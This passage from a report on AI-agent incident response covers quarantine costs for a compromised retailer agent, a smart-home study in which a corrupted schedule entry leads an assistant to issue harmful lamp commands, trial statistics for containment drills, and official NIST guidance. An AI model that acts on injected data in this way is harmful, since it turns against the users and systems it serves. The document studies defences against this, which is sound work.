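The two numbers in each sum are for Reviewer's gate and Records' gate. The £4 assumes that each accepted message has a 1 per cent chance of causing a £400 refund that the retailer can't recover, and the £40 assumes a 10 per cent chance for each remaining entry. The time to the last acceptance has no separate cost because the message counts already reflect it. The results should still include it, since a faster attacker could send far more messages in 30 seconds than in five.

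Block and trace saves £242 in a real incident. Keeping sender block but ordering the quarantine at second 30 would save £240, because the 120 early messages account for £480 of both totals.

If the alarm is false, tracing does no good but still causes £130 of disruption, so it pays off only if there are fewer than two false alarms for each real incident. With a detector whose alarms are right 9 per cent of the time, the retailer would lose about £1,300 to false alarms for every £242 it saved. It would do better to block the sender first and start the trace once an investigator has confirmed the compromise.

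Zhan and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a smart-home system. An assistant used a schedule with a corrupted entry to answer users and control a lamp. A separate automation agent never read the schedule. If the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every harmful lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock, their own system, also prevented the harmful commands, but its full quarantine left only 9 answers correct.

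When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, blocking the schedule let through an average of 13 harmful commands per run. Airlock let through none and kept all 10 of the automation agent's commands, whereas blocking every device stopped that agent entirely. These figures are averages over five runs, and the researchers gave Airlock the fault's starting point. The results still show that the better design can depend on when the alert arrives, so the retailer should repeat its drill with early and late orders.

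The drill should also run under heavy load. Based on pilot runs, Zhan and colleagues allowed 400 milliseconds for a control command to take effect, but in the main runs the slowest 1 per cent of commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the retailer runs the stolen-key case 20 times without a failure. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from yes-or-no trials, then runs from zero to

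z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ (20 + 3.84) = 16%,

where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. A true failure rate of about 16 per cent is therefore still compatible with the result. Even a cluster that fails one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 trials in a row.

An upper limit of 1 per cent requires at least 3.84 × 99 clean trials, which rounds up to 381. Khan's 300 clean runs for each model give a limit of 1.3 per cent. If one trial fails, reaching the 1 per cent limit takes 563 trials in all, but the retailer should find the cause, fix it and start counting again rather than add trials until the figure looks acceptable.

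*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed once in ten grouped runs for no known reason. If those runs were independent, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would be about 2 to 40 per cent. With a true failure rate of one in ten, ten such runs would show no failures about a third of the time.

The limit applies to each case separately. Running all eight cases 381 times takes 3,048 trials, or about 23 days on one copy of the cluster at 11 minutes per trial. Splitting about 381 trials between the eight cases would leave 48 for each, and 48 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.4 per cent.

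The trials also have to be independent. The 1,200 messages that the test program sends after the order don't count as 1,200 trials, because the same few gates check them all against the same lists. Repeating an identical drill also adds little, because the gates are deterministic code. Liu and colleagues got the same result in 60 rounds and declined to treat them as 60 random samples. The retailer will learn more by varying the timing of the order, the load and which gate fails to receive the order, much as Khan varied the workflows. Even then, the limit covers only the conditions in the drill, and an attacker will look for others.

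### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official guidance of 2026 on such tests is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary document from the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It recommends that people and AI systems try to break the controls before deployment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

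The practices also include drills and a check before restarting after an incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work, and verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

Reader's compromise wouldn't count as an incident under the document's main definition, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, criticises this exclusion. It adds that the document's monitoring list omits identities and access tokens, which a quarantine has to block.

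NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and write guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Its report on a May workshop lists credential revocation and containment based on what an agent may do as areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

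The October practices, as National Law Review summarises them, do not specify a number of trials or a maximum exposure window. The retailer and Supplier's company therefore have to agree on their own pass marks, and should do so before the first drill, while neither knows which result would suit it. For example, they could require Supplier's gate to refuse Reader within five seconds of the order in 381 varied trials, and require a repeat drill whenever either company changes its gates or agent framework.
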